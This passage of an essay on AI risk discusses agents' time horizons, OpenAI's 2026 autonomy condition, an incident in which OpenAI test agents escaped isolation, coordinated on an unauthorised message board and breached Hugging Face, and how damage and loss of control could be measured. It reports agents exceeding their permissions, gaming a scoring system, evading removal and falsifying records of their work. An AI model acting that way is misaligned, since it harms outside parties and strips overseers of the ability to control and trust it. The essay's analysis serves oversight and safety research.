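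Agents can also correct their errors, which the constant-rate model ignores. Suppose the agent splits the work into one-hour stages, a reliable test at the end of each stage shows whether it succeeded, and the agent can repeat a failed stage with a fresh 96% chance. The results change enormously:

| What the agent can do after a failed stage | Success over 40 stages | Success over 2,000 stages |
|---|---|---|
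| Nothing | 18% | about $2 \times 10^{-38}$ |
| Retry once | 93% | 3% |
| Retry twice | 99.7% | 86% |
| Retry without limit, but one failure in ten ends the whole attempt | 84% | 0.015% |

With two retries per stage, the year-long project goes from almost certain to fail to likely to succeed, although the agent is no better at any single hour of work. Programming often allows such retries, since a programmer can run the code, see that it fails and change it. The last row is closer to a struggle against people. If one mistake in ten alerts someone who can shut the agent down for good, its chance of lasting 2,000 stages is about one in 7,000, no matter how many times it can retry after the other mistakes.

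An AI system's high failure rate is most reassuring when its failures are hard to undo. That condition applies much more to a system hiding from investigators than to one working for a company that wants it to succeed.

Retries help less in practice than in the table because some failures repeat. An agent that lacks a necessary skill won't acquire it by trying again. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always solved another third. Under a constant failure rate, eight independent tries at a task at the horizon would almost certainly include a success. But if GPT-5 had even odds on each try at the remaining third, eight tries would solve only about 67% of such tasks.

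Running many copies also raises the chance of success. If each of 20 independent copies has an 18% chance of completing a 40-hour task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. The reliability of a single copy is therefore a poor guide to the risk when one success is enough to cause a disaster. Copies can also work together, sharing what they learn and finishing one another's work, so a group may keep going for much longer than any one copy could.

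### OpenAI's condition about long-range autonomy

In February 2026 OpenAI made a version of the short-horizon argument part of its safety rules. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this capability but could not rule it out, so it applied safeguards against customers who might misuse the model.

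OpenAI also had to decide whether it needed extra safeguards against GPT-5.3-Codex itself when staff used the model inside the company. Its Preparedness Framework seemed to require them for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI called this wording ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that the model had such autonomy or a tendency to misbehave in the relevant ways.

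A reasonable argument for this condition is that a model would need the skill to break into systems, and probably also the ability to carry a plan through, to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research unnoticed. A model that can't carry a plan through may be fairly safe even if it is excellent at breaking into systems.

But OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no threshold for how much was too much. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well agents use a computer's command line. The other evidence was mixed. The model solved none of the attack scenarios from the security company Irregular that required planning over several stages, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. A company that has no good way to measure an ability has weak grounds for leaving out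 a safeguard just because it lacks evidence of that ability.

OpenAI also assumed long campaigns in its wider analysis of cyber risk. It concluded that the gravest risks come from attackers who combine many capabilities over time, and that these risks are "best assessed in terms of operations or campaigns, rather than discrete actions". That is plausible for spies and criminals who start from outside, but an agent that already has access to a country's banks and hospitals does not need a campaign.

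### The Hugging Face incident

Five months later, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been running several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. It had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from that investigation and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

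| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 to 8 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, and rebuild the affected service, which also wipes the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of parts of Hugging Face's systems |
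| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to agents in its own research systems, and it starts stopping the test runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part in the attack |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for the company's internal systems. Some private test data ended up in a public dataset. In a 28 July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products. The breach was serious, but the damage was far below the thresholds in state law.

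The agents' aim was narrow. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. They continued for days because they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had found their answers, and they hoped to learn more about that system from Hugging Face's data. The extra work did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

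The attack on Hugging Face ended partly by luck. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face's security team had detected the intrusion and removed the remaining agents the next day. Inside OpenAI's network, agents continued for six more days.

People had earlier chances to intervene. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. The staff who handled the outage in July did not know what colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI has software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company later estimated that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the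 breach.

### What July shows about February

The incident did not disprove OpenAI's judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, which may well have lacked the autonomy for anything similar. There is also no good reason to blame the February condition for the missing safeguards, because OpenAI deliberately switched off its usual protections to measure the models' full ability, and might have done so under a stricter rule too.

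The incident shows how quickly such a judgement can stop being useful. Within five months OpenAI had models that combined advanced hacking skill with days of persistent, unauthorised work. OpenAI seems to have learned this from the attack rather than from a test designed to reveal it.

It also shows a problem with assessing one agent at a time. METR thought that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, a second agent with the same task found the main board about ten hours after the first agent set it up. The first agent gave the second a dossier of the work so far, and the second went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the rest. The effort could therefore continue when individual agents stopped, which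 a 50% horizon for one agent would not have measured.

The agents did not work as a disciplined group, though. They duplicated and disrupted one another's work, some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when the same test used ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, so the incident is poor evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

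It is also limited evidence about lasting disempowerment. The agents adapted well to technical obstacles, and they had a new board soon after OpenAI's repairs wiped the old one. But the staff who made those repairs were fixing an outage and did not know the board mattered. For most of the eleven days from 8 to 19 July, nobody at OpenAI was trying to remove the agents. Hugging Face did try, and the agents lost their access. This agrees with METR's finding earlier in the year that agents were better at starting an unauthorised deployment than at keeping it running.

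### Evidence about single incidents

A company that wants to prevent a single disastrous incident needs to know how much damage one action can do and how long people would take to stop the next one. Suppose *n* copies of an agent each take up to *v* actions a minute, no action can cause more than *d* dollars of damage, and people need τ minutes to stop them all. The total loss is then at most

$$L_{\max} = n\,v\,d\,\tau$$

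Fifty copies of an agent that each take two actions a minute, with a limit of $10,000 per action, can destroy at most $30 million in 30 minutes and about $16 billion in eleven days. These limits don't depend on the agent's time horizon, because an agent that can only manage five-minute tasks can do all of this damage through a series of such tasks, or in one second if it has the wrong permissions.

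The limit per action matters more than the speed of the response. If one command can erase the records of every bank in a country, stopping the agent a minute later does not prevent the loss. The figure for *d* also has to include indirect effects, such as the failure of businesses that depend on the banks. These effects are hard to estimate, and companies will tend to guess too low. They can get better figures by listing everything an agent has permission to change, then checking whether they could restore each item from a copy the agent cannot reach.

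OpenAI's February document contains a modest example of suitable evidence. The company had noticed that its coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's changes. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting changes, rewarded the model for leaving them alone, and built a test to see whether this worked. Such a test addresses accidents directly and is just as relevant to a model with a very short horizon. But a lower rate of destructive actions does not limit the damage. If an agent makes a million changes a day and one in ten million is disastrous, a disaster will happen about every ten days.

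A realistic drill for measuring the time to interrupt an agent would start the clock at the agent's first harmful action, give staff no warning, and include the time they need to find every copy and get permission to stop it. After the July incident, OpenAI told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Those 30 minutes begin when the alert reaches somebody, but the longest delays in July came earlier, while people had seen part of the problem and did not understand it. OpenAI is now clarifying who may stop a run, and wants fully automatic shutdowns for the worst cases.

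Limits on an AI system's permissions would not help much against an attacker who uses it only for advice, because the attacker takes the actions. For weapons in particular, evaluators need to find out how much a model's answers improve the chances of success for people who would otherwise fail. A time horizon for software tasks is nearly useless for this.

### Evidence about lasting disempowerment

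The most useful tests for disempowerment would have people try hard to remove the AI systems. Evaluators could give a group of agents a foothold in a closed network, tell skilled defenders about it, and record how long the agents survive, whether any return after the clean-up, and how their chance of surviving changes from one removal attempt to the next. That change matters because control can become permanent only if the risk of losing it falls fast enough.

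Existing tests include little active response from defenders. AISI's Zero Energy network had no staff to respond to an intrusion. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex included a scenario that temporarily locked the agent out if it set off too many defences at once, and the model failed that scenario once OpenAI had closed an unintended shortcut. An automatic lockout is far easier to deal with than people who investigate, change their methods and call for help. Even good results against human defenders would cover only part of what a takeover requires, since an AI system also needs electricity, equipment and people or machines to maintain it if it is to last for years.

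Even excellent tests of AI systems can only partly show whether people could recover control, because that also depends on what people can still do themselves. A ministry that uses AI for its pension payments could switch the AI off in one region for a week each year and see whether the payments still arrived. If they arrived later every year, officials would know, while they still had time to hire and train people, that they were losing the ability to take the work back. A country could run similar tests on its power grid, courts or army, beginning with small exercises that put nobody at risk.

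People also need to be able to find out what AI systems have done. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had more than a thousand extremely long records and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. In about 7% of the records, agents had successfully falsified some of what they had done, although all the cases METR found were small tests. There is no sign that this misled the investigation in any important way. But if people can find out what some AI systems did only by relying on others, their ability to take back control depends on systems they may be unable to check independently.
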